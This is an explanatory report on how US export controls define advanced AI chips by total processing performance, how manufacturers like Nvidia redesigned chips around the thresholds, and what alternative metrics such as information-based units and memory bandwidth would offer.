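# Alternatives to operation counts for defining controlled AI hardware

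## How operation counts define a controlled chip today

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge may leave the country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the rules have covered the processors that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. BIS decides which processors to control mainly by their operation count, the number of arithmetic operations a chip could in theory perform each second.

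Anyone can read an operation count off a datasheet, but the count leaves out memory and is hard to apply to hardware that does not compute by digital multiplication and addition. Other measures could replace or supplement it, including memory bandwidth and capacity, a chip's speed on a standard task, the energy it uses per answer, and the abilities of the AI models it can train or run.

### The control list and its entries

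BIS lists the items it controls on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and describes a kind of product, often by numerical limits. It also gives the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence. ECCN 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Classification, which comes before export, means deciding which entry, if any, a product falls under.

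Other controls depend on who the buyer is. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the best known of these, the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people to whom exporters may not ship listed items without a licence. A control-list entry for a chip, however, must let an exporter classify the chip largely from its properties, before anyone knows who will buy it or how they will use it. This limits the measures the entry can use.

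An entry's technical thresholds can change separately from the destinations it covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) set the current 3A090 thresholds in an interim rule that October, and its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) repeats them unchanged. The destinations have changed several times since, most recently in November 2026, when BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

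### Total processing performance

The official operation count in 3A090 is total processing performance, or TPP. It starts from one small piece of arithmetic. Running a neural network consists very largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and each number in the result is a sum of products. The chip multiplies an input by a weight (one of the numbers the model learned in training), adds the product to a running total, and moves on to the next pair. One such step, D = A × B + C, is a multiply-accumulate. A chip's MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of these steps it could perform per second, in trillions. Then

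TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

summed over all the processing units on the chip.

The factor of 2 follows industry datasheets, which count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The TOPS or FLOPS figure that a manufacturer prints (trillions of operations, or floating-point operations, per second) is therefore usually twice the MacTOPS. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. TPP uses the bit length of the longer input to the multiplication, so a chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers and keeps the running total in 32 bits counts as an 8-bit chip.

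Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. Its peak in 16-bit arithmetic is about 989 trillion operations per second, or 494.5 MacTOPS, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16. The 8-bit calculation gives about the same result because the H100 performs twice as many operations per second, about 1,979 trillion, at half the bit length.

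The bit-length weighting is meant to give a chip the same score at different bit lengths. Multiplying shorter numbers takes less circuitry, so halving the length commonly allows about twice the rate. Without the weighting, the H100 would have two scores, one double the other, and any threshold would have to specify the bit length it applied to. In BIS's own example, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

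The weighting is still a convention, and it assumes that an 8-bit operation is half as useful as a 16-bit one. If a model gives equally good answers with 8-bit weights, switching to them doubles the work its owner gets from the H100 without changing the chip's TPP. TPP therefore doesn't capture much of what users have gained from lower-precision arithmetic.

Three further rules determine a chip's TPP. If the chip handles several bit lengths with different results, the highest TPP counts. If it has a faster mode for sparse matrices, where the hardware can skip the many entries that are zero, only the dense rate counts. BIS also assumes that the chip's rate is the highest the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so nobody has to run the chip to classify it. This is a major practical advantage, but it also means that TPP describes a peak that real programs rarely sustain.

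### Performance density and the thresholds

A buyer can get around a limit on a whole chip's TPP by wiring together several smaller chips. The 2023 rule, issued after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell below the 2022 limits, added a second measure called performance density. This is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres, where a die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. A chip that does a lot of arithmetic for its area has a high performance density, whatever its size. The applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern manufacturing processes. It excludes memory dies and silicon from older planar processes.

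The two measures combine as follows.

| Part of ECCN 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 can fall under either tier of 3A090 or neither, depending on its die area. On a die of 300 square millimetres, its density is 6.7 and it falls under 3A090.a. At 500 square millimetres, the density is 4 and the chip falls under 3A090.b, the lower tier. At 700, the density is 2.9 and the chip is outside both. At a TPP of 2,400 or more, a single die cannot be made large enough to avoid both tiers. Even at 2,400, a chip needs more than 1,500 square millimetres to get below a density of 1.6, while lithography machines print single dies of at most about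 860, so only a package with several large dies could have enough area.

A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt from 3A090.a and 3A090.b if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. The exemption covers many gaming graphics cards, and it makes the status of a mid-range chip depend partly on how the manufacturer presents it. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is listed whatever its intended market, although one intended for other markets may qualify for an exception from the licence requirement.

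### Three jobs for one number

BIS first used TPP to determine which chips are on the control list. It has since based two other kinds of rule on TPP, and a substitute metric that works for one of these three uses may not work for another.

Defining a controlled item means making a yes-or-no decision about a product. The decision is made once for each design, on paper, usually by the exporter. The main requirement is that two people with the same datasheet reach the same answer.

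A chip under 3A090 needs a licence for China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually reviewed applications with a presumption of denial, meaning that an applicant should expect refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this in January 2026 for certain exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS now reviews these applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with its main memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic performance as the H100, so its TPP is also about 15,800, which is far above the 4,800 at which a chip joins the list but below the 21,000 at which the presumption of denial applies again.

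An applicant must also meet several other conditions, including sufficient supply for American customers and a check of each shipment by an independent laboratory. The applicant must report the chip's interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with devices outside its package), the capacity of the DRAM inside the package, and the chip's peak power consumption at maximum TPP. BIS therefore already collects several figures that a future threshold could use, although the rule sets no limit on any of them. The rule also caps the aggregate TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau at 50 percent of the aggregate TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States. Because this cap compares shipments of a single product, counting chips would work just as well.

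Metering, by contrast, measures how much computing power somebody uses. Until late 2026 a Chinese company could rent time in a foreign data centre on chips that it could not have bought. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, restricts such rentals. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which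 includes China. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

"Significant" here means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share resources and balance their workloads as one unit. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or to 2,500 chips exactly at the 4,800 TPP threshold.

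A limit on total computing power needs a measure that can be added up across different products, as TPP can. For example, 500 H100s and 1,000 chips that score 4,000 each have a combined TPP of about 11,900,000, just under the limit. The total is easy to calculate, but it includes every fault in the individual scores. BIS says it wants to keep these companies from obtaining enough computing power for "training or running" advanced models, but training and running a model make different demands on a chip.

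### Why peak operations predict some AI work badly

TPP describes only a chip's arithmetic units. Those units need a constant supply of numbers, which comes from several kinds of memory.

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is ordinary main memory. It is cheap, holds a lot of data, and sits on chips separate from the processor. HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is stacked DRAM placed right beside the processor and joined to it by a very wide connection, so far more data can cross per second. SRAM (static random-access memory) is on the processor die itself. It is the fastest of the three, but each bit takes up much more silicon, so a processor can hold only a small amount.

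BIS already controls HBM sold on its own without counting operations. Under 3A090.c, the measure is bandwidth divided by the area of the package or stack, and the limit is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. That rule does not cover HBM that shares a package with a chip whose dominant function is processing. TPP and performance density determine whether such a chip is controlled.

How much the memory matters depends on what the chip is doing. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it answers a question in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once. The chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for every token in the prompt, often thousands, so it does a lot of arithmetic per fetch. The speed of the arithmetic units therefore usually limits how fast prefill runs, and TPP is a fair guide to performance.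 Training is similar because it also processes many tokens together.

Decode is the phase in which the model produces its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to read the model's weights again for each new token. When it serves a single user, it uses each fetched weight in only one multiply-accumulate, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data. Operators reduce this waiting by decoding answers for many users together, so that one fetch serves all of them. The gain is limited because the chip also has to read back stored intermediate results for each conversation, which unrelated users can't share. Memory bandwidth therefore often matters more in decode than peak arithmetic speed, and two chips with equal total processing performance (TPP) can differ widely in how fast they answer.

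BIS faced this problem in practice with Nvidia's H20, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The Congressional Research Service says the H20 has fewer cores than the H100 but has HBM3, a fast generation of stacked memory, and that Nvidia optimised it for inference (running a finished model) and memory bandwidth. Cutting cores lowers the TPP but does much less to slow decode, where many of the cores would have been idle. In 2025 the government told Nvidia to apply for a licence to sell the H20 in China, and BIS approved sales that August. The H20 is evidence against using TPP to measure decode performance, but only weak evidence against using it to measure training performance, since having fewer cores does slow training.

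Until 2006, American regulators rated computers by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), an interagency group abandoned the formula because it had not kept pace with computer architecture. It rated systems built from cheap, widely available microprocessors on a par with special-order vector machines, which mattered more to national security. The replacement, adjusted peak performance, was another operation count, with a heavier weight for vector processors. The control list in the 2023 rule still applied it to digital computers above 70 weighted teraFLOPS. Regulators can evidently improve an operation count by adding weights, but a weight for architecture would not show how quickly a particular chip can access its memory,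 which is the information missing for decode.

### Hardware with no multiply-accumulate to count

The other complaint about TPP is that its formula does not clearly apply to some chips. For example, an analog chip can store each model weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny cell in a grid. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. Each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in a column add up on a shared wire. Each column's total current is a sum of products that the model needs, but no circuit has carried out a separate multiplication or addition.

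One could credit the grid with one multiply-accumulate per cell each time the chip reads it. A grid of a million cells, read 100 million times a second, would then have 100 MacTOPS. But TPP also requires a bit length, and a voltage has a noise level instead. The bit length could be based on the resolution of the converters that turn digital inputs into voltages or on the accuracy of the final result, and the two may differ. At 8 bits the chip's TPP is 1,600, the lowest figure at which 3A090.a or 3A090.b can apply. At 4 bits it is 800, and neither can apply.

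The wording poses a prior problem for analog grids, because both paragraphs cover integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units". BIS lists in-memory processors among its examples, and an analog grid may well share its die with digital circuits, but it is far from obvious that the grid's work should count towards the digital circuits' score. The entry for computers, 4A090, does not resolve this. A note says that "computers" includes analog and hybrid computers, but the entry covers them only if they contain an integrated circuit that meets the limit in 3A090.a, which again requires digital processing units.

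An older entry, ECCN 4A004, defines "optical computers" and "neural computers" by their design rather than by operation counts. Optical computers use light to represent data, and neural computers imitate neurons in hardware that can change its own connections in response to earlier data. An exporter can apply these definitions without knowing how many operations the machine performs. But 4A004 has no lower limit on performance, so it covers a slow laboratory prototype as well as a machine that could rival a data centre full of H100s.

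## What makes a metric neutral, hard to game and easy to verify

TPP is easy to calculate from a datasheet, but it predicts decode speed poorly and does not clearly apply to an analog grid. Any replacement will have faults too, and four tests help to compare the options: how well a metric predicts performance on AI work, whether it is neutral between technologies, how hard it is to game, and how easy it is to verify.

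### The four tests

A metric has predictive value if products with higher scores do more useful AI work and products with equal scores do about the same amount. The type of work has to be specified, because the same metric can rank chips well for training and badly for decode.

A metric is neutral between technologies if two products that do the same work get the same score, however they do it. TPP arguably fails this test because it has no agreed value for an analog grid. A limit on DRAM bandwidth would also fail, because a chip that keeps all its data in SRAM has a DRAM bandwidth of zero, however fast the SRAM is. A metric that applies in the same way to digital, analog, optical and other hardware is called paradigm-neutral.

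Gaming a metric means designing, configuring or reporting a product so that it scores below a threshold while keeping most of its usefulness for AI. No published threshold can rule this out, because manufacturers know what it is. A metric is harder to game the more usefulness a product must lose to score below the threshold. If halving the score also halves the useful work the product can do, the manufacturer gains only what the regulator meant to allow.

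Verifiability is how easily someone other than the manufacturer can get the same score when the product is classified. Reading a public datasheet takes little effort, and testing the product in a laboratory takes more. If the score depends on trade secrets, an outsider may be unable to check it at all.

A metric can do well on some of these tests and still be useless. A chip's weight, for example, is neutral between technologies and easy to check with a scale, but it indicates almost nothing about AI performance.

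The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) says that a computer rating had to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit, and a single number. Most of these requirements make a rating easier to verify. Independence from software helps because two examiners need not agree on which program to run. But it also makes the rating a worse predictor of an application's speed, because better compilers and tuning can sometimes double that speed, according to the guide.

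Suppose two chips each have a TPP of 2,300, but chip B's memory is four times as fast as chip A's. On a particular language model, A produces 20 tokens per second for a single user and B produces 80. A TPP limit cannot distinguish them, but a limit of 50 tokens per second on that task would restrict only B, which is the right result if the aim is to control decode.

Suppose B's manufacturer submits a run at 45 tokens per second using untuned software. That result would put B below the limit. Companies usually tune their software hard for a timed test because customers reward a high score, but here the manufacturer wants a low one. An examiner who doubted the result would have to tune software for an unfamiliar chip and then defend the new figure. TPP is easier to verify, although the timed test predicts decode speed better.

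### Designing just below the line

Nvidia has redesigned products around American thresholds twice. The 2022 version of ECCN 3A090 covered chips that had both an operation count of 4,800 or more, calculated much as TPP is now, and an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip before the H100, narrowly met both conditions, with a count of about 5,000 and a bandwidth of 600, and the H100 met both easily.

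Nvidia had to change only one specification to take a chip off the list, and it chose to lower the interconnect speed. *Where the Chips Fall*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the resulting A800 at 400 gigabytes per second and the H800 at 300, though the usual figure for the H800 is 400. Either way, both chips were below the limit, and they did the arithmetic that AI models use as fast as their predecessors did.

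Slower connections between chips slow training somewhat, because thousands of chips training one model constantly exchange partial results. But each chip does most of its arithmetic on its own, and programmers can arrange for it to calculate while data is in transit. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its new thresholds were based on TPP and performance density and did not limit interconnect.

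Nvidia then lowered TPP instead. The H20 performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 2,370, just below the 2,400 threshold in 3A090.b.1. On a die the size of the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, its performance density is 2.9, below the 3.2 in 3A090.b.2. Because interconnect bandwidth no longer counted, the H20 kept the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second.

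Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming graphics card has a TPP of about 5,300, too high for the exemption that covers many gaming cards. For the RTX 4090D, Nvidia reduced the number of cores from 16,384 to 14,592, which brought TPP down to about 4,700 and made the card exempt. Without the exemption, the 4090D would fall under 3A090.a because its performance density is well above 5.92.

| Redesigned product | Original | Specification altered | Original figure | New figure | Threshold |
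|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| H800 | H100 | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 400 (CSIS: 300) | 600 |
| H20 | H100 | TPP | 15,800 | 2,370 | 2,400 |
| RTX 4090D | RTX 4090 | TPP | 5,300 | 4,700 | 4,800 |

The interconnect limit was easy to game because Nvidia could meet it with little loss to the buyer. TPP was much harder to game for training and prefill, where the H20 lost about 85 percent of the H100's peak arithmetic. It was easy to game for decode, since neither threshold limited memory. The RTX 4090D has only 11 percent less TPP than the RTX 4090, but the RTX 4090 was only about 10 percent above the threshold. Any threshold will separate some products that are nearly the same, so a small redesign close to it is weak evidence against the metric.

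Regulators can also respond to chips redesigned around a threshold by changing the threshold. CSIS quotes Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, as saying of such chips, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But the government did not restrict the H20, one such chip, until 2025.

### Disabling features that somebody could restore

A manufacturer can also build a fast product and sell it with some of its capability switched off. This does no harm if the change is permanent, such as when the factory burns out the fuses that connect part of a circuit. But if a software setting or licence key controls the capability, the buyer may turn it back on after export.

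Regulators have to decide whether to rate a product as shipped or as it could later be upgraded. The 2006 guide from the Bureau of Industry and Security covers computers that can run faster once the customer pays an extra fee. If only the manufacturer or its authorised agent can unlock the extra speed, the exporter rates the machine as shipped and recalculates after any upgrade. That is reasonable for a few large machines whose maker stays in touch with their owners, but it is a weaker safeguard for chips that pass through several resellers.

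*Export Controls* (2000), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes an alternative called "end-user attainable performance". Under this approach, a computer shipped with one processor but slots for four would be rated as if it had all four, since the customer could buy the other three separately without a licence. Critics told GAO that examiners could not apply the idea consistently. For instance, a customer might later fill the slots with next-generation processors whose speed nobody could know in advance.

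The 2022 chip rule took the stricter approach to interconnect bandwidth, covering chips that could be programmed to reach 600 gigabytes per second as well as those that already did. CSIS nonetheless describes "configurable" speeds, which a buyer could adjust after the sale, as one way around that limit. The rule's wording covered such chips, but an examiner still had to find out what bandwidth a chip could be programmed to reach.

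### Reporting a lower figure

Manufacturers can sometimes game a metric by misreporting a chip's specifications without changing the chip. According to CSIS, they could understate the interconnect speed. They could also understate TPP, because BIS relies on the highest rate that the manufacturer claims. Regulators have some protection when a company sells one chip worldwide, because it has a good commercial reason to advertise the chip's full speed, but that reason is absent when a chip is designed for a single restricted market.

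A vague definition lets a company report a low figure without lying. The 2022 rule counted trillions of "operations" per second without defining an operation, and a commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the industry had no consistent definition either. Counting each multiply-accumulate as one operation instead of two would halve a chip's score, which could take a chip with a count of 9,000 off the list. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and replaced it with the explicit TPP formula, which makes it clear when a reported figure is false.

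### Adding up permitted devices

The remaining kind of gaming is done mostly by the buyer, who connects enough devices to match a controlled machine, even though each device is accurately rated and under the threshold.

This was the main complaint in GAO's 2000 review. The United States then required a licence to export computers above 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to countries such as China and Russia. People had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from computers that needed no licence. GAO cites an analysis by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, which found that such clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Connecting the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost.

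Officials told GAO that a few military problems could not be split among separate computers working in parallel, and a limit on single machines still had some effect on those. Such a limit has less effect on language models, which developers routinely divide among thousands of chips.

BIS added performance density to counter this kind of gaming, but it cannot stop buyers from combining many inefficient chips. About seven H20s match the peak arithmetic throughput of one H100, though the buyer must pay for more silicon, power and connections between chips. A per-product threshold can make this aggregation expensive, but capping it requires a limit on total quantities.

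### The ratings that came before TPP

The history of American computer controls gives some idea of how theoretical ratings age. From 1991 to 2006, exporters calculated a computer's composite theoretical performance (CTP) in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula covered many kinds of operation and weighted each by 1/3 + (word length)/96, where word length is the number of bits in the numbers involved. A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full, and an 8-bit operation as about 0.42.

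CTP was meant to be calculated on paper, but it became hard to verify. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its 2006 guide that some calculations required confidential details of a computer's design, and that even experts who had those details struggled to agree on the result. The formula also became less accurate at predicting real performance. GAO reports that officials, industry representatives and academics met in December 1997 to compare it with the performance of real machines, and found discrepancies of up to a factor of 2. They still considered MTOPS effective for rating a single computing element, but expected the discrepancies to grow.

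By 2000 the government and industry experts whom GAO consulted called MTOPS "outdated and invalid". It left out the time a processor needs to fetch data from memory, the speed of the connections inside the computer, and the way its processors exchange information. GAO's 1998 report, also titled *Export Controls*, had already identified the underlying problem, which is that MTOPS indicates a computer's raw speed but not its actual speed on a given application.

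A Commerce Department advisory committee considered three replacements, and GAO recorded the objections to each. The simplest was to count processors, but nobody could agree on what a processor was. Another was a Japanese environmental measure that related watts per MTOPS to the size of the computer's box. The committee rejected this measure because two equally fast machines could get different scores if one had a bigger box. Performance density is similar in that a larger die lowers the score, but adding silicon costs far more than enlarging an empty metal case.

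The third was Linpack, a benchmark that times a computer solving a large set of linear equations. Linpack measures what a machine achieves, and the committee called it an accepted industry standard. But the result changes with the operating system, and the exporter may not know which one the customer will use. Some industry representatives said that companies would never agree on a benchmark, and that once the government chose one, designers would find ways around it. The committee recommended only further study.

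Other experts proposed using the Top 500, a published ranking of the world's fastest computers by benchmark results. A computer might need a licence if it was fast enough to rank 500th, for example, or 100th. Supporters told GAO that anybody could repeat the benchmark, and that such a threshold would follow the progress of the whole field instead of jumping whenever one or two new chips appeared.

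The government chose another theoretical rating. GAO later noted that a panel of government and industry representatives agreed in 2004 on a simpler method, adjusted peak performance (APP). In 2005, the United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, and the members accepted it unanimously. The United States adopted it in April 2006.

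APP counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers (the computer's version of scientific notation) of 64 bits or more. For a computer with n processors,

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ,

where R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other kind. The unit is the weighted teraFLOPS, or WT.

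The weights reflect some measured performance, but an exporter can still do the calculation on paper. Vector machines usually achieved a larger share of their theoretical peak than other machines, and according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, their 0.9 weight reflects the share observed on applications that mattered to regulators. In the guide's examples, a processor in the Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer, has a peak about 3.5 times that of AMD's Opteron, an ordinary server processor, but its weighted score is about ten times as high.

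This made APP better than CTP at ranking the supercomputers of 2006, and most exporters could calculate it from public documents. But the formula was far from neutral. To count as a vector processor, a design needed at least two vector units and eight vector registers, each holding at least 64 numbers. An otherwise identical design with registers for 32 numbers would have received a third of the weight. A processor that could not handle 64-bit numbers scored zero, so even a fast chip designed only for 8-bit AI arithmetic would have had an APP of zero.

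Under APP, exporters also did not have to add up the nodes (individual computers) of a cluster that used a standard network such as Ethernet. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's examples, such a cluster with four Opteron processors in each node scores 0.00624 WT, regardless of how many nodes it has. A Cray XT3 with 1,024 equally fast Opterons scores about 1.6 WT, because a specially designed network joins its processors. A cluster of 256 nodes would have the same number of processors but score 1/256 as much. The special network was certainly better, but the difference in scores exaggerated its advantage.

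### Measuring information instead of operations

An 8-bit operation has counted as about 0.42 of a 64-bit one under CTP, nothing under APP, and one eighth under TPP. Hawkins and Vuduc (2025), in *Back to Bits*, see these repeated corrections as a sign that the basic unit is wrong. They write that for about 40 years, people could mostly assume a FLOP (floating-point operation) meant an addition or multiplication of 64-bit numbers in a standard format. Computers now use many shorter formats, and some newer kinds of hardware make random errors, so two machines with the same FLOPS rating may do quite different amounts of work.

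Bandwidth figures have become harder to compare for a similar reason. When nearly all AI chips kept their models in HBM, HBM bandwidth was a fair basis for comparison. Some newer chips use SRAM instead, so their bandwidth figures are for a different kind of memory.

The argument is much stronger for analog and optical chips than for new processors that work directly on tables with three or more dimensions. Those processors' arithmetic still breaks down into multiply-accumulates, so TPP can count it.

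Hawkins and Vuduc, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, propose measuring computation with the mathematics that engineers use for communication. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 how to calculate the amount of information that a telephone line or radio link can carry, whatever the messages mean. Hawkins and Vuduc treat a computing operation as the same kind of channel and measure its performance by the number of bits of information that get through from its inputs to its results.

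The calculation starts with entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A number that is equally likely to have any of 256 values has an entropy of 8 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which seeing the output Y reduces uncertainty about the input X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. A circuit that always gives the same answer passes no information. A circuit that only reports which of two numbers is larger passes at most 1 bit.

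The amount also depends on which inputs arrive, so Hawkins and Vuduc define a chip's capacity as the highest value of I(X;Y) across all patterns of inputs. Multiplying this capacity by how many times per second the chip performs the operation gives a rate in bits per second.

For example, a circuit that multiplies two 2-bit numbers, each from 0 to 3, takes in 4 bits but has only seven possible outputs (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9). Its capacity is the base-2 logarithm of 7, or about 2.8 bits. The other 1.2 bits are lost because some different inputs give the same product.

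A simpler approximation is to add up the bit lengths of the inputs, do the same for the outputs, and take the smaller total. Hawkins and Vuduc use this method and get roughly the same accounting as TPP. The H100 can multiply about 494.5 trillion pairs of 16-bit numbers per second. Each pair contains 32 bits, so the total is about 15,800 trillion bits per second, which matches the chip's TPP of about 15,800. Both calculations include a factor of 2, which counts the two inputs here but a multiplication and an addition in TPP.

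The new unit could improve on TPP by accounting for random errors. If each output bit has a 5 percent chance of flipping, it carries only about 0.71 bits of information, and the chip's score falls accordingly. Another of Shannon's formulas gives the capacity of one analog reading as ½ log₂(1 + S/N), where S/N is the power of the signal relative to the noise. A signal with 1,000 times the power of its noise carries about 5 bits per reading. An examiner would no longer have to choose between the resolution of an analog chip's converters and the accuracy of its results.

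But an examiner would still have to decide where an operation begins and ends. The analog grid described earlier, which reads a million cells 100 million times a second, could have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. If each cell counts as a separate multiplication of two 8-bit numbers, the grid processes 1,600 trillion bits per second. If the whole grid counts as one channel, its inputs are 1,000 8-bit numbers, so at most 8,000 bits can pass in each reading, or 0.8 trillion per second. The stored weights add nothing to this total because they stay the same from one reading to the next.

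The two answers differ by a factor of 2,000. Hawkins and Vuduc add channels together only when they are independent. The cells in a column are not independent, because they share an output wire, which favours the lower figure. Yet a digital chip that performed the same multiplications one at a time would get the higher figure. A usable rule would have to define what counts as one operation for each kind of hardware, and much of the unit's neutrality would depend on that choice.

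The metric's predictive value is also uncertain. In this framework, copying data counts as computation. A circuit that copies two 2-bit numbers passes all 4 bits, while a circuit that multiplies them passes fewer. Hawkins and Vuduc see this as a strength because one unit can then describe both arithmetic and memory. They suggest treating a chip's memories and connections as successive stages of a single channel, which might capture how slow memory limits decode. But how often a chip has to fetch data depends on the model and the number of users, so a regulator would first have to specify a workload.

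Manufacturers do not publish channel capacities, and Hawkins and Vuduc acknowledge that mutual information can be difficult to calculate, though they expect practical approximations to be good enough. Their current method covers only digital hardware without random errors, and they leave the rest for later work. An examiner could apply the simple approximation to a digital chip today, but the result would be close to the TPP that BIS already has. The method is still unfinished for analog chips, where a different result would be most useful.

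## Memory bandwidth as a threshold

Most manufacturers list a chip's memory bandwidth, in gigabytes or terabytes per second, on the same datasheet as its operation count. Bandwidth is a much simpler supplement to TPP than a new unit of computation. The US government has already used it to restrict one Nvidia chip and to sort licence applications for others.

### Why decode waits for the weights

A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100's main on-chip cache (SRAM) holds about 50 megabytes, less than a thousandth of that, so nearly all the weights stay in HBM and must be read into the processor again for every token.

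Both the arithmetic and the fetching take time. A chip can calculate with some weights while others are on their way, but it cannot finish a token before the slower of the two jobs is done. If P is the chip's peak number of operations per second and B is its memory bandwidth, then

time per token ≥ the larger of (operations per token ÷ P) and (bytes per token ÷ B).

Turning this upside down gives a limit on speed:

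tokens per second ≤ the smaller of (P ÷ operations per token) and (B ÷ bytes per token).

Engineers call this the roofline bound, because its graph has a slope where memory sets the limit and a flat top where arithmetic does. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) use an equivalent form, which compares the number of operations a program performs per byte fetched with P ÷ B, the number the chip could perform in the time it takes to fetch a byte. When the program's number is lower, the chip waits for memory. For 8-bit operations, P ÷ B is about 590 on an H100, while decode for a single user needs only two operations per byte, a multiplication and an addition for each one-byte weight.

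### An H100 and an H20 on the same model

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP but more memory bandwidth. The standard data-centre H100 has 3.35 terabytes per second (a version for ordinary expansion slots has 2.0). CP24's *Nvidia’s new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025), a Reuters report, gives 4 terabytes per second for the H20. The H20 has more bandwidth because it has six working HBM stacks, each supplying about 0.67 terabytes per second, while the H100 has five.

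At two operations per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion operations per token. For a single user, it also has to read 70 gigabytes from memory per token. This limits the H100 to 3,350 ÷ 70, or about 48 tokens per second, and the H20 to 4,000 ÷ 70, or about 57. If arithmetic were the only limit, the H100 could produce about 14,100 tokens per second and the H20 about 2,110. The H100's arithmetic units could therefore sit idle more than 99 percent of the time.

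When an operator serves several users in a batch, the chip produces a token for every user each time it reads the model's weights. With the same bandwidth, ten users can therefore get ten times as many tokens in total as one user, until the chip reaches its arithmetic limit.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,370 |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 1,979 | 296 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
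| Most tokens per second, 1 user | 48 | 57 |
| Most tokens per second, 10 users in total | 479 | 571 |
| Most tokens per second, 44 users in total | 2,106 | 2,114 |
| Most tokens per second, 100 users in total | 4,786 | 2,114 |
| Most tokens per second, 300 users in total | 14,100 | 2,114 |

The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users and gets no faster after that. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users and keeps getting faster until nearly 300. Model size cancels out of this calculation, so the crossover is the same for any model with 8-bit weights, as long as the chip uses all of them for every token. Splitting the model over several chips doesn't change the crossover either, if the connections between them are fast enough, because each added chip raises the arithmetic and bandwidth limits equally.

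Each metric predicts performance in part of this table. The H100 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, and with 300 users it can produce 6.7 times as many tokens. The H20 has 19 percent more bandwidth, and with up to 37 users it can be 19 percent faster. A regulator who looked only at TPP would badly underrate the H20 for small batches, and one who looked only at bandwidth would rank the H20 above the H100 for every purpose, including training.

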